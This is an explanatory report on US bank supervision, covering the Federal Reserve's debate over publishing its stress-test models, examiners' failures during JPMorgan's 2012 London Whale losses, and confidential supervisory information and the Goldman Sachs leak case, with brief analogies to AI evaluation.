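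A bank that knows the model can look for assets whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose the model applies a 7 per cent loss rate to all business loans in the recession, but the invented bank knows from its own records that loans to one industry would lose 12 per cent. It moves $10 billion from ordinary business loans into that industry, which pays higher interest. Its projected loan losses do not change, but its actual losses in such a recession would rise by $0.5 billion, or nearly 0.8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The move might also improve its test result, because the extra interest counts as revenue. Some designers of AI tests keep their questions private for a similar reason.

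If several banks make the same discovery, they may all buy the same assets and lose money together when those assets fail. Banks might also stop building their own models and manage their risks with the official one, which would spread its mistakes through the industry. Regulators call this a "model monoculture". Aiken and colleagues, who wrote the memo in support of publication, acknowledge the danger. They also warn that public consultation could delay changes to the models while risks build up in assets for which the test projects low losses.

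The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, published its stress test as a detailed rule in 2001. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator had not re-estimated the model's equations during the housing boom and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. The model badly underpredicted mortgage defaults, and the government took control of both companies in September 2008. The case shows how a published model can become outdated, though a regulator can neglect a secret model too.

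Banks objected that secrecy made their requirements arbitrary. A bank that had to raise another billion dollars could not check whether the model represented its business accurately. It could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, and Morgan Stanley did so and had its buffer cut from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent in September 2025. Outside economists had even less information. From 2019 the Federal Reserve published some details of the models' structure and most important variables, but it withheld the coefficients, which determine how much each variable matters, so nobody outside could test the equations.

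### When secrecy backfires

Secrecy can also discourage lending that would benefit the economy. In the theory Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams present in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), a bank that does not know the regulator's model may avoid a good investment for fear of failing the test, but revealing the model may let banks exploit its errors.

An invented example shows the tradeoff. A bank can hold safe bonds or make new loans. It knows whether the loans are good or poor, but not how the secret model will treat them. With good loans it passes the test 80 per cent of the time, and with poor loans 40 per cent. The loans earn the bank an extra $100 million if it passes, and failing costs it $200 million.

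The bank makes good loans, which bring an expected gain of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = $40 million, and avoids poor loans, which bring an expected loss of 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80 million. Secrecy works well here because the bank can best predict the model's result from its own estimate of the risk. If the regulator published the model, the bank would make the poor loans that the model wrongly passes and refuse the good ones that it wrongly fails.

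If failing instead costs the bank $500 million, even good loans have a negative expected value, 80 − 100 = −$20 million, and the bank buys bonds. Publishing the model would lead the bank to make the good loans that the model passes, but also some poor ones. If failing costs only $50 million, poor loans become worthwhile, at 40 − 30 = $10 million. The bank makes them and usually fails the test, whereas with a published model it would avoid the loans it knew would fail. Leitner and Williams reach a similar result for cases in which failing a bank also harms the public. Under certain conditions, secrecy is the worse policy when failure costs the bank either very little or a great deal.

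A regulator could keep the model secret and revive lending by making the test easier to pass. But to set the right pass mark, it has to know a lot about the bank, including how strongly the bank wants to avoid failure. Leitner and Williams find that publishing the model is better when the regulator is uncertain enough about these things. Their theory therefore does not settle the American dispute, which depends on two things neither side has measured well: how large the models' errors are and how strongly banks react to the requirement.

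### How much the secret models still revealed

In practice, banks could infer a lot from past results. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015), Glasserman and Tangirala compared the losses that the Federal Reserve projected for each bank in 2013 and 2014. The two years' figures were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank with high projected losses one year could expect high projected losses the next. Results for the different scenarios in the 2014 test were also closely correlated. Glasserman and Tangirala argued that the tests were becoming less informative and recommended more varied scenarios.

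Even a perfect correlation between two years' projected losses would not necessarily let a bank predict its capital requirement. If every bank's projected losses rose by a third, the correlation would still be perfect, but many buffers would jump. A bank also could not learn from last year's results how the model would treat an asset it had not held before, which is what it would most need to know to game the test.

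Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that bank share prices moved more, up or down, and trading was heavier when the Federal Reserve released its stress test results. The effect was stronger for riskier and more indebted banks. They found no evidence that the releases had led analysts to do less research. Investors may have been reacting in part to decisions about dividends and buybacks, which the Federal Reserve announced around the same time, so the market may have learned less from the models than these findings suggest.

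### The lawsuit and the 2025 proposal

The 2020 buffer turned the argument over secrecy into a legal one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must generally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule can bind anyone. The banks argued that the models and scenarios now determined a binding capital requirement and were therefore rules subject to this process. On 23 December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comment on both. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued it in federal court in Ohio.

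The Federal Reserve published its plan in October 2025 in a formal proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). It also released its models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. Under the proposal, it would publish updated documentation each year and invite comments on the next scenarios and on any "material" change to the models.

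The staff memo defines a material change as one that could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by at least 0.1 points. For the invented bank, 0.2 points is $130 million. Only a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one counts as a model change, so the Federal Reserve could apparently re-estimate an old equation on new data without waiting for public comments. That would help it avoid the mistake the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made, but it would still have to consult the public before adding a model for an important new risk.

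Under the proposed calendar, the Federal Reserve would publish the draft scenarios around 15 October, give the public at least 30 days to respond, and finalize them by 15 February. It would also use banks' balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December as the starting point for the test, so banks would still have to fix their starting positions before they saw the scenarios, although they would already know the models.

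In the Federal Reserve (2025) press release, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave avoiding litigation as one reason to publish the models. She also considered publication a matter of due process, since banks should know the rules they have to follow, and argued that officials should not set capital requirements out of reach of "meaningful public scrutiny". According to the staff memo, publication would also let outside economists find mistakes, banks see how a new line of business would affect their capital requirements before entering it, and investors make better use of the results.

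The Board approved the proposal by six votes to one. Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, voted against it and gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected banks to buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, and to make their balance sheets look safer than they were or take out temporary hedges that would not survive a real crisis. He also expected them to hold less spare capital once they could predict their requirements, and to spend less on managing risk.

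Barr was particularly worried about who would comment, because banks have reason to complain about assumptions that raise their capital requirements but not to point out those that lower them. He argued that over the years this could work as a "one-way ratchet" that makes the test steadily easier. If the critics turned out to be right, the Federal Reserve could not undo the disclosure, because banks would already know the models.

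Barr and the Board also disagreed about the immediate effect on capital. Barr calculated that in the 2024 or 2025 test, the new models for credit, market and operational losses would have left banks' capital ratios about 1 percentage point higher, or about $115 billion in total. The Board expected its changes to the revenue models to largely offset this, leaving total requirements about the same. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue models rely partly on banks' own estimates of their income and costs, which banks would have reason to make more optimistic. If he is right about the offset, the change would weaken requirements even if no bank gamed the test.

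As an alternative, Barr had proposed a month earlier, in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), that the Federal Reserve stop turning test results into capital requirements. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025), he wanted officials to set capital levels separately and fit them more closely to each bank's condition. The Federal Reserve could then keep changing its scenarios and models without consulting the banks. Banking Dive reports that the Bank Policy Institute responded that this was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

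The system that the Federal Reserve created in 2020 combined secret models with an automatic requirement. Bowman would publish the models, while Barr would instead end the automatic requirement. His approach would preserve the element of surprise but also bring back some of the official discretion that banks found hard to predict when the Federal Reserve could reject their plans.

### A test that did not count

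On 4 February 2026 the Board froze every bank's buffer until 2027. Bowman said in a press release (Federal Reserve, 2026) that waiting for public comments would let staff correct any faults in the models before calculating new requirements. Barr dissented again, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). He wanted the buffers to reflect the risks banks were currently taking, and saw the freeze as an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

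The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records only five responses to the first public consultation on a scenario, which had just ended. One commenter tried and failed to reproduce the Federal Reserve's figures for economic output, inflation and other variables from the published documents, the kind of check that secrecy had prevented. Another thought the recession and the accompanying market shock were too severe to be plausible. Barr might take that objection as the start of his ratchet, but the final scenarios remained much the same as the draft. Five comments in one year are too few to show which way the process will push the test.

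The Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test on 32 banks, generally with the previous year's models. In the hypothetical scenario, unemployment rose to 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fell by 39 per cent. In the results that the Federal Reserve (2026) released in June, every bank stayed above its minimum capital requirement, and the combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points despite more than $708 billion of projected loan losses. The results did not change any bank's capital requirement. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that large banks then paid record sums to their shareholders.

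These results are comfortable partly because banks now hold much more capital. According to the staff memo, the tested banks' common equity ratios have more than doubled since 2009, and their common equity has grown by over $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve credits both stress tests and stricter capital rules for the increase. It introduced the two over the same years, so it is impossible to tell from these totals how much the tests contributed.

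### The final rules of September 2026

The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). They largely follow the 2025 proposals, though Bowman had announced earlier that month that two new provisions came from public comments (Campbell, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, 2026). The first rule commits the Federal Reserve to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models, and it settles the models for the 2027 test.

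Banks with large trading businesses will now face two sudden market shocks in each year's stress test instead of one, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the bank greater losses, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline. This could make the test somewhat harder to game, since a hedge that protects a bank against one shock may lose money in the other. The change does not affect the loan models, so a bank can still look for assets whose risk the published equations underestimate.

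The second rule introduces the two-year average, which the Federal Reserve will wait until 2028 to apply so that both tests in the average use models that have been through public comment. The average will apply only to banks that took part in both years, and some of the smaller banks generally take the test every other year. The Federal Reserve again expects total capital requirements to stay about the same.

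Bowman argued that the reforms would keep the test sensitive to risk and give the public more assurance that banks' capital requirements reflect their risks. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the reforms and predicted more accurate results and better planning by banks. Barr warned that the final rule would significantly weaken the test, and that officials would come to rely on it even though it could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, now works for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. He went further than Barr, calling the test an increasingly hollow exercise and urging the Federal Reserve to stop using it to set capital requirements. Like Barr, he would rather have supervisors use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

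The banking groups told the Ohio court on 3 December that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*), so the court will not decide whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully have kept its models secret. Evidence on whether banks game the published models will take longer, because banks will not face a binding test with those models until 2027.

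## Examiners inside JPMorgan Chase during the 2012 trading losses

In March 2012 JPMorgan Chase passed the Federal Reserve's stress test while one of its offices was building a trading position that would cost the bank at least $6.2 billion that year. Two agencies had about a hundred examiners assigned to the bank, and none of them understood the position until after newspapers had written about it. Investigators later published unusually detailed accounts of which reports the examiners received, which they overlooked and what the bank kept from them.

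### How the losses built up

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank did not lend out. Its main portfolio mostly held highly rated securities, and grew from $70 billion to $350 billion after 2008 as customers looked for a safe place for their money. The CIO also traded credit default swaps in London, in a smaller portfolio called the synthetic credit portfolio. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and compensates the buyer if a particular borrower defaults, much as an insurer would. JPMorgan described the portfolio as protection against losses on its loans and investments.

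In late 2011 the portfolio made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt, but in January 2012 it began losing money. The bank wanted a smaller portfolio, but closing the positions would have meant accepting losses at once. The traders instead sold protection on financially stronger companies to balance the protection they held on weaker ones. The two sides did not move together as the traders had hoped, so they made the positions larger. The portfolio's net size grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. By then the CIO could not close its positions without moving prices against itself. Rival traders had noticed, and nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale.

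JPMorgan could afford the loss. It still earned $21.3 billion in 2012 and ended the year with about $160 billion of Tier 1 capital. The examiners failed to recognise and correct weak risk management at an otherwise healthy bank.

### Where the examiners were

The OCC supervised JPMorgan's national bank, where the CIO made the trades, and had about 65 examiners on site. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised the whole group for the Federal Reserve, had roughly 40 more. According to the newspaper, neither agency had put anyone in the CIO's offices in London or New York. The examiners usually worked with the departments they considered riskiest, and the CIO's main business looked conservative.

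The OCC's specialist trading team typically completed four to six targeted examinations a year. Within the CIO, the agency concentrated on the $350 billion portfolio because that portfolio had grown so fast. The legal arrangements also made regulators' responsibilities less clear, because the bank moved the swap positions at the end of each month to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve regulated. OCC examiners later said they did not know what the Federal Reserve required of such subsidiaries, or whether it looked at these transfers.

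### What the bank withheld

The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained the bank's emails and internal reports. The report concludes that the bank kept the OCC poorly informed about the portfolio for years. The CIO started the portfolio in 2006 but first identified it by name to the OCC in January 2012, in a routine report about a breached risk limit. The CIO also renamed and rearranged its portfolios several times, which made them hard to follow.

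In early 2012, the CIO left details of the portfolio out of its regular reports to examiners, and it failed to send some monthly reports while its London position was tripling in size. The bank also withheld daily profit figures for several weeks because its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought they gave the OCC too much information, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. Those figures covered the separate investment bank, so they would not have exposed the London position, but the examiners saw from the dispute how firmly the bank could resist a request.

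The figures the CIO did record were also too favourable. Dealers quote a range of prices for a swap, and the traders had normally valued their positions near the middle. In early 2012 they began using prices from the more favourable end of the range, which hid about $430 million of losses by mid-March, so even an examiner who read every profit report would have underestimated the losses.

The CIO's managers told the OCC in late January that they planned to shrink the portfolio, but then expanded it. On 13 April, a week after the first press reports, Dimon dismissed the story as a "tempest in a teapot", and his finance chief told analysts that regulators regularly received information about the positions. Senate investigators found that the OCC had received no regular data on them.

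### What the examiners had and did not use

The bank's deception only partly explains the failure. *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014), an audit by the Treasury Office of Inspector General, which oversees the OCC, concluded that the agency had many opportunities to act. Examiners had identified the CIO's lack of risk management policies in July 2010 and issued a supervisory finding. According to the Senate investigators, Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, raised lengthy objections with the lead examiner. The audit found that the CIO's response to the finding was unsatisfactory and that the OCC neither challenged the response nor checked whether the CIO had complied. The examiners also had concerns about the CIO's internal auditors, but planned to follow up only in 2012.

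The examiners could also have asked about the portfolio's profits. In late 2011, the supposed hedge made an unprecedented gain on one bankruptcy. The examiners should have asked how large the bet was, because a portfolio that can gain that much can also lose a great deal. The OCC's unpublished internal review, which the auditors read, later advised examiners to investigate outsized gains as well as losses.

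In January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that JPMorgan expected to exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. The bank reported the breach to the OCC and said that a new model would soon reduce the CIO's figure by 44 per cent. On 30 January the bank switched to the new model, and the breach disappeared although the bank still held the positions.

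JPMorgan's own task force described an error in the model in its 2013 report on the losses. To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 per cent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 per cent. This made the portfolio look about half as volatile as it was. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its published first-quarter average for the CIO from $67 million to $129 million.

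A model that almost halved the measured risk during a limit breach gave examiners reason to be suspicious, even if they had not found the spreadsheet error. According to Mother Jones, an OCC official agreed at the Senate hearing that the new measure should have been a red flag. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels from January to April 2012. Another measure, of the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in credit prices, exceeded its limit by more than 1,000 per cent in April. The bank's routine reports to the OCC recorded breaches, but the agency did not investigate the trading that caused them. It also failed to notice that some monthly reports had not arrived.

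### When they understood

Press reports on 6 April finally led the OCC to ask about the position, and the bank's first explanations largely satisfied the agency. In early May JPMorgan told the OCC that the portfolio had lost about $1.6 billion, and on 10 May it publicly announced a loss of roughly $2 billion. The OCC ordered the bank to improve its controls in January 2013 and later fined it $300 million.

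The Treasury Office of Inspector General believed that a stronger and earlier response might have limited the losses. The first breaches came in January, and the position was still growing in March, so there was time to stop some of the trades. An examiner who asked questions in January would have met managers who, the OCC's internal review concluded, were not forthcoming. But the OCC could have enforced the 2010 finding and required proper risk policies more than a year before anyone had a large loss to hide.

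### Three examinations that never happened

The New York Fed had noticed the CIO even earlier, but it carried out none of the three reviews planned or recommended between 2008 and 2010, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). In 2008, New York Fed staff planned to review the office's trading for the bank's own account. In 2009, a Federal Reserve team conducting a horizontal review recommended a full examination of the office. In 2010, the New York Fed planned to examine the office's governance, risk appetite and risk management.

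One reason was the financial crisis. In September 2008 the New York Fed had to create supervisory teams for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had just become bank holding companies, while also helping to run emergency lending. Its officials said they triaged their work. Poor planning controls also made it easy for an unfinished examination to drop off the list. The New York Fed could have told the OCC why it was worried about the CIO and asked it to take on the work. Federal Reserve guidance called for this kind of cooperation, but the inspector general found that no such conversation took place.

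In 2011 the New York Fed reorganised the JPMorgan team and lost much of what the old team knew about the CIO. A new leader took over in July, only months before the portfolio grew rapidly. The inspector general also found that both the old and new teams had relied heavily on a few key people. Several staff did not know what their continuous monitoring of the bank was supposed to produce. The inspector general recommended that the Federal Reserve require staff to record and follow up the problems they found, and make old supervisory papers easier to search.

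The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General would not say whether any of the three examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses behind the losses. The 2008 review would have covered a much smaller portfolio, while the one planned for 2010 was closer to the problems that later emerged. The inspector general interviewed more than 35 staff at the agencies but nobody at JPMorgan, and at first published only a four-page summary, according to American Banker's *N.Y. Fed Botched JPMorgan London Whale Scrutiny*.

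### Does more attention make banks safer?

A spectacular failure can make examiners look worse than they are, because nobody hears about the losses they prevent. Their effect is also hard to measure. Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would make supervision look harmful. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which a bank received more attention for reasons unrelated to its condition.

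In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used the Federal Reserve's geography to study the effects of closer supervision. Each of the Fed's twelve regional banks supervises its own district, and its staff pay particular attention to the largest banks there. A bank of a given size might be among the largest in one district but rank much lower in another. The researchers used supervisors' records of their working hours to confirm that top-ranked banks received more attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

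The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had steadier earnings and suffered less when the industry was in trouble, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is good evidence that supervisory attention can reduce risk without obviously hurting the bank, although a top-ranked bank may also differ from its match in ways the data do not capture, such as its prominence in the local economy. The result is also weak evidence about JPMorgan, because no similar bank ranks low in another district.

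Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared federal and state bank examiners in the United States. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examinations on a schedule set in advance, so both sets of examiners rate the same bank within a short period. If federal examiners regularly give it a worse rating, they are probably stricter, since the bank's condition did not determine whose turn it was.

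*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal examiners, so the difference affected banks' behavior as well as their ratings. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. This comparison is weaker than the others because states with lenient examiners may have had more fragile banks for other reasons.

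Two later studies looked at what happens when supervisors have less time. In 1983 the federal agency for savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the office's supervisory staff left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that the institutions supervised by that office then grew faster, took more risks and were more likely to fail than those elsewhere. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022), Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend used Federal Reserve working hours to estimate that the shift of examiners towards the largest banks after 2008 raised risk on average across all banks, because smaller banks received less attention.

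A single visit from examiners can also change a bank's decisions. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (2023), Diana Bonfim and colleagues studied large inspections of Portuguese banks' loan files. Banks sometimes keep lending to failing companies to avoid admitting that earlier loans have gone bad. After an inspection, a bank became 20 per cent less likely to refinance a company whose debts exceeded its assets.

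These studies support paying for more examiners, but most of them concern ordinary lending, where an examiner can assess from a loan file whether the borrower will repay. Trading positions change faster and are harder to value. The agencies had plenty of staff at JPMorgan, and the extra hours that these studies measure would have helped only if examiners had spent them on the Chief Investment Office.

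### Residence, rotation and a second opinion

After the London losses, the OCC began moving examiners from the largest banks' buildings into its own offices. Examiners who work away from a bank are less likely to adopt its view of itself, and they can more easily compare notes with those assigned to other banks. But they lose the informal conversations that might reveal a problem before it appears in a report. At JPMorgan, much of the neglected evidence was in documents that examiners could have read from anywhere, so working in the bank's building did not help, though working beside the London traders might have.

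The European Central Bank separates continuous supervision from on-site inspection. One team follows each large bank, mostly off-site, and its leader generally serves for three to five years. The head of an on-site inspection normally comes from outside that team. The bank therefore gets a second group of examiners with no earlier judgement to defend, though they have to learn about the bank quickly.

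Rotating examiners protects their independence but loses knowledge, as the New York Fed found in 2011. The OCC's five-year limit applies only to the lead examiner, whose remaining colleagues can remember what the bank promised. Replacing much of a team at once is riskier, unless the old team leaves a list of unresolved concerns that the new one has to work through. The loss of knowledge would be greater still for a group as small as the six METR staff at Anthropic.

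Horizontal reviews bring in people who can see when one bank is unusual, but those reviewers usually have to persuade someone else to act. The 2009 team identified the JPMorgan office that later made the losing trades but could not make the New York Fed examine it.

Doubts can also weaken as they pass up through a supervisor's own ranks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. In excerpts that ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life released in 2014, her colleagues worry about a Goldman deal but question the bank only gently, and a superior presses her to soften her criticism of Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether her judgement of Goldman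 was right.

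## Confidential examination findings and the Goldman Sachs leak

Most of what the public knows about the examiners at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs comes from a Senate investigation, two inspectors general and an examiner who made secret recordings. American law otherwise keeps examination files from the public and even from the bank's own investors. The files' contents are called confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, ratings, supervisory findings and letters between a bank and its supervisor.

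### The report belongs to the agency

The examination report a bank receives from the Federal Reserve is the property of the Federal Reserve Board, under the *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations. With a few exceptions, the bank needs written permission from the Board's general counsel before it can show the report to an outsider. The other agencies have similar rules.

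The restriction also covers other documents that contain the information. If examiners criticise a bank for skipping valuations of office buildings and its directors discuss the criticism at a meeting, the passage in the minutes that describes the finding is confidential too. The restriction does not cover the bank's lending policy, because the bank wrote it for its own purposes, although it does cover the copy in the examiners' files. The bank can therefore tell the public that many of its valuations are out of date, but not that its examiners have complained about them.

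The bank may share the finding with its directors, employees, affiliates, lawyers and auditors. It may also tell a consultant who needs the information and has agreed in writing to protect it. Investors are not among the permitted recipients. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* adds that a bank may not tell a prospective buyer, a private litigant with a subpoena, or the insurer that covers its directors against lawsuits.

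Securities law, by contrast, requires a listed bank to tell investors about important problems. In practice, the bank describes the problem but leaves out the supervisor's opinion of it. Investors may then read about weak controls without learning that examiners have demanded repairs three years in a row. A bank can ask for permission to say more, but the law firm Gibson Dunn warned in 2020 that approval often takes too long for a merger or a lawsuit.

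### Information requests, lawsuits and prosecutions

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but its eighth exemption covers anything "contained in or related to" reports on the examination or condition of a financial institution. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 8*, a guide to the case law, shows that courts have read those words broadly, applying the exemption to follow-up letters, state examiners' reports and reports on whether banks obeyed consumer law. The exemption can cover a whole report, including parts unrelated to the bank's condition.

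In a 1978 case, the campaign group Consumers Union sought reports on banks' compliance with a law about disclosing the cost of credit. According to the opinion on Justia, the court agreed that Congress had mainly wanted to prevent bank runs, but it still allowed the OCC to withhold the reports. Courts have also protected records about banks that had already closed, on the theory that managers at other banks will speak more freely if they know such records will stay confidential. Congress made one exception in 1991. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a material amount, the agency's inspector general must review what went wrong, and the agency must release the review on request without using the exemption to redact information about the bank.

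In a lawsuit, the agencies rely on the bank examination privilege, which is narrower because it protects their opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material. The privilege is also qualified, so a judge can order disclosure if the need for the evidence is strong enough. Judges consider whether the evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the case is, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. In a shareholders' suit over office lending, a court might release the examiners' count of outdated valuations but withhold their opinion of the managers.

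Because the agency owns the material, taking it can be theft of government property. Another statute makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers without permission. An agency can also fine bank employees who misuse examination material, or ban them from the industry.

### From the New York Fed to Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the New York Fed for almost seven years and became the main contact for a mid-sized New York bank. He had to resign in March 2014. *Goldman Sachs Fined $50 Million Over Ex-Employee's Theft Of Regulatory, Confidential Data* (Burroughes, 2015) reports that this was partly because he had taken his work BlackBerry abroad without permission and tried to falsify records to hide it. On 21 July he joined the Goldman Sachs group that advised other financial institutions, and Goldman soon put him to work for the bank he used to supervise.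 According to Courthouse News, New York State's financial regulator said this broke a restriction on his employment after leaving the New York Fed.

Bansal's friend Jason Gross still worked at the New York Fed. Over about ten weeks, Gross gave him roughly 35 confidential documents on some 20 occasions. Bansal passed the material to colleagues at Goldman.

The fullest account is in the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist* against Goldman and the charges published with it against Joseph Jiampietro, the managing director Bansal worked for. Jiampietro had been a senior adviser to the head of the FDIC. The Federal Reserve alleged that he asked Bansal for much of the material. His lawyer told Fortune (2016) that Jiampietro had never requested confidential supervisory information from anyone or used it for anyone's benefit.

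The leaked documents mostly concerned a Goldman client, which the Federal Reserve calls Bank A. They were useful because Goldman sold advice on how to satisfy regulators. According to the charges, three days after Bansal started work, Gross sent him an unpublished framework for judging how banks manage risk. A bank that knew the examiners' criteria could prepare for the examination, and Goldman used the framework in at least five sales pitches. In August its bankers copied or paraphrased two New York Fed surveys of Bank A in a presentation to another bank, Bank B. The surveys concerned stress testing and the risk of relying on faulty models, the subjects on which Goldman hoped to advise Bank B.

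Bank A, for its part, wanted Goldman's advice because it wanted regulators' approval to buy another institution. It had its past examination reports but could not simply give them to its investment bankers. With the reports from Gross, Goldman could see which criticisms Bank A had to answer. Bank A then hired Goldman for further work on the examiners' recommendations.

The most sensitive item was Bank A's new CAMELS rating, which would affect whether the bank could make the acquisition. The Federal Reserve alleges that Bansal gave Jiampietro the expected scores on the evening of 23 September, and that Jiampietro circulated them the next morning, before the examiners had met with Bank A to deliver them.

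The scheme ended on 26 September, when Bansal emailed confidential material to a Goldman partner, who recognised it and alerted the compliance department. Goldman had not been monitoring its email for such documents. A week later, it dismissed Bansal and Jiampietro and reported the matter to the New York Fed, which dismissed Gross in October. The New York Fed had lost about 35 documents through one of its own staff and learned of the leak from the firm that had received them.

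| | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rohit Bansal | Guilty plea to misdemeanour theft; two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine; permanent ban from banking |
| Jason Gross | Guilty plea to misdemeanour theft; one year's probation and community service; ban from banking |
| Joseph Jiampietro | Permanent ban from banking, which he accepted in 2022 |
| Goldman Sachs | $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve; three years without new consulting work that needed the state's permission to see confidential material |

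The Federal Reserve Board (2016) also ordered Goldman to improve its controls and barred it from rehiring those involved. The Board had sought a $337,500 fine from Jiampietro as well as the ban, but the Federal Reserve Board (2022) mentioned only the ban when it announced the end of the case.

At Bansal's sentencing, the judge said the crime had caused no harm, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case*. Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"* reports that he also called the documents "innocuous". That description is hard to reconcile with the rating, because someone who learned early that Bank A's acquisition was likely to fail or succeed could have traded its shares, although nobody accused Goldman of doing so.

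Rules on changing jobs gave limited protection here, because a cooling-off period can keep a former examiner away from a bank he supervised but does not stop a friend still at the agency from sending him files. Other departing staff have taken documents themselves. The Department of Justice's *Former Senior Analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Pleads Guilty* describes an analyst who stole confidential files shortly before resigning to start a new job. In 2019 a Federal Reserve employee who was leaving after a poor performance review printed more than 50 restricted documents over several weekends, according to American Banker's *Ex-Fed employee admits to stealing bank stress-test data*. The documents contained information used in the stress tests, whose models were still secret.

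Confidential supervisory information can also leak from banks. Banking Dive reports that the Federal Reserve barred a former finance chief of the Bank of Jackson Hole after he had more than 280,000 of the bank's documents copied to a private account. He wanted the documents, some of which contained supervisory information, for a possible lawsuit against the bank. An evaluator who has studied one AI developer's safeguards would likewise know things that a competitor or its consultant would pay for.

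### Is the secrecy worth it?

Defenders of secrecy argue first that it makes people candid. A loan officer may admit that a policy is not working if the admission will stay out of the newspapers, and an examiner may write more bluntly. *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act*, from ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adds that the protection lets examiners respond quickly when they need to. But secrecy did not make JPMorgan candid in 2012, and examiners can demand documents whether or not a bank trusts them. A stronger argument is that managers who expect publication may ask for fewer frank memos, which would leave examiners with fewer to demand.

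Fear of a run is a stronger reason to keep a bank's examination file confidential while the bank is open, because publishing a rating of 4 could cause the bank to fail even if its managers were already fixing the problem. That fear does not explain keeping the file confidential after the bank has closed. ACUS concluded that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the potential harm once an institution no longer operates, though the courts have generally sided with the agencies. A closed bank's file may still reveal the condition of other banks that lent to it, which is a reason to remove those passages before releasing the file.

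Secrecy also lets supervisors act early. An examiner can privately question a new trading strategy on weak evidence, but if her criticism were going to be published, she would have to wait until she could defend it in public. But private warnings are easy to drop, as the OCC's 2010 finding at JPMorgan showed, because shareholders and journalists don't know to ask about them.

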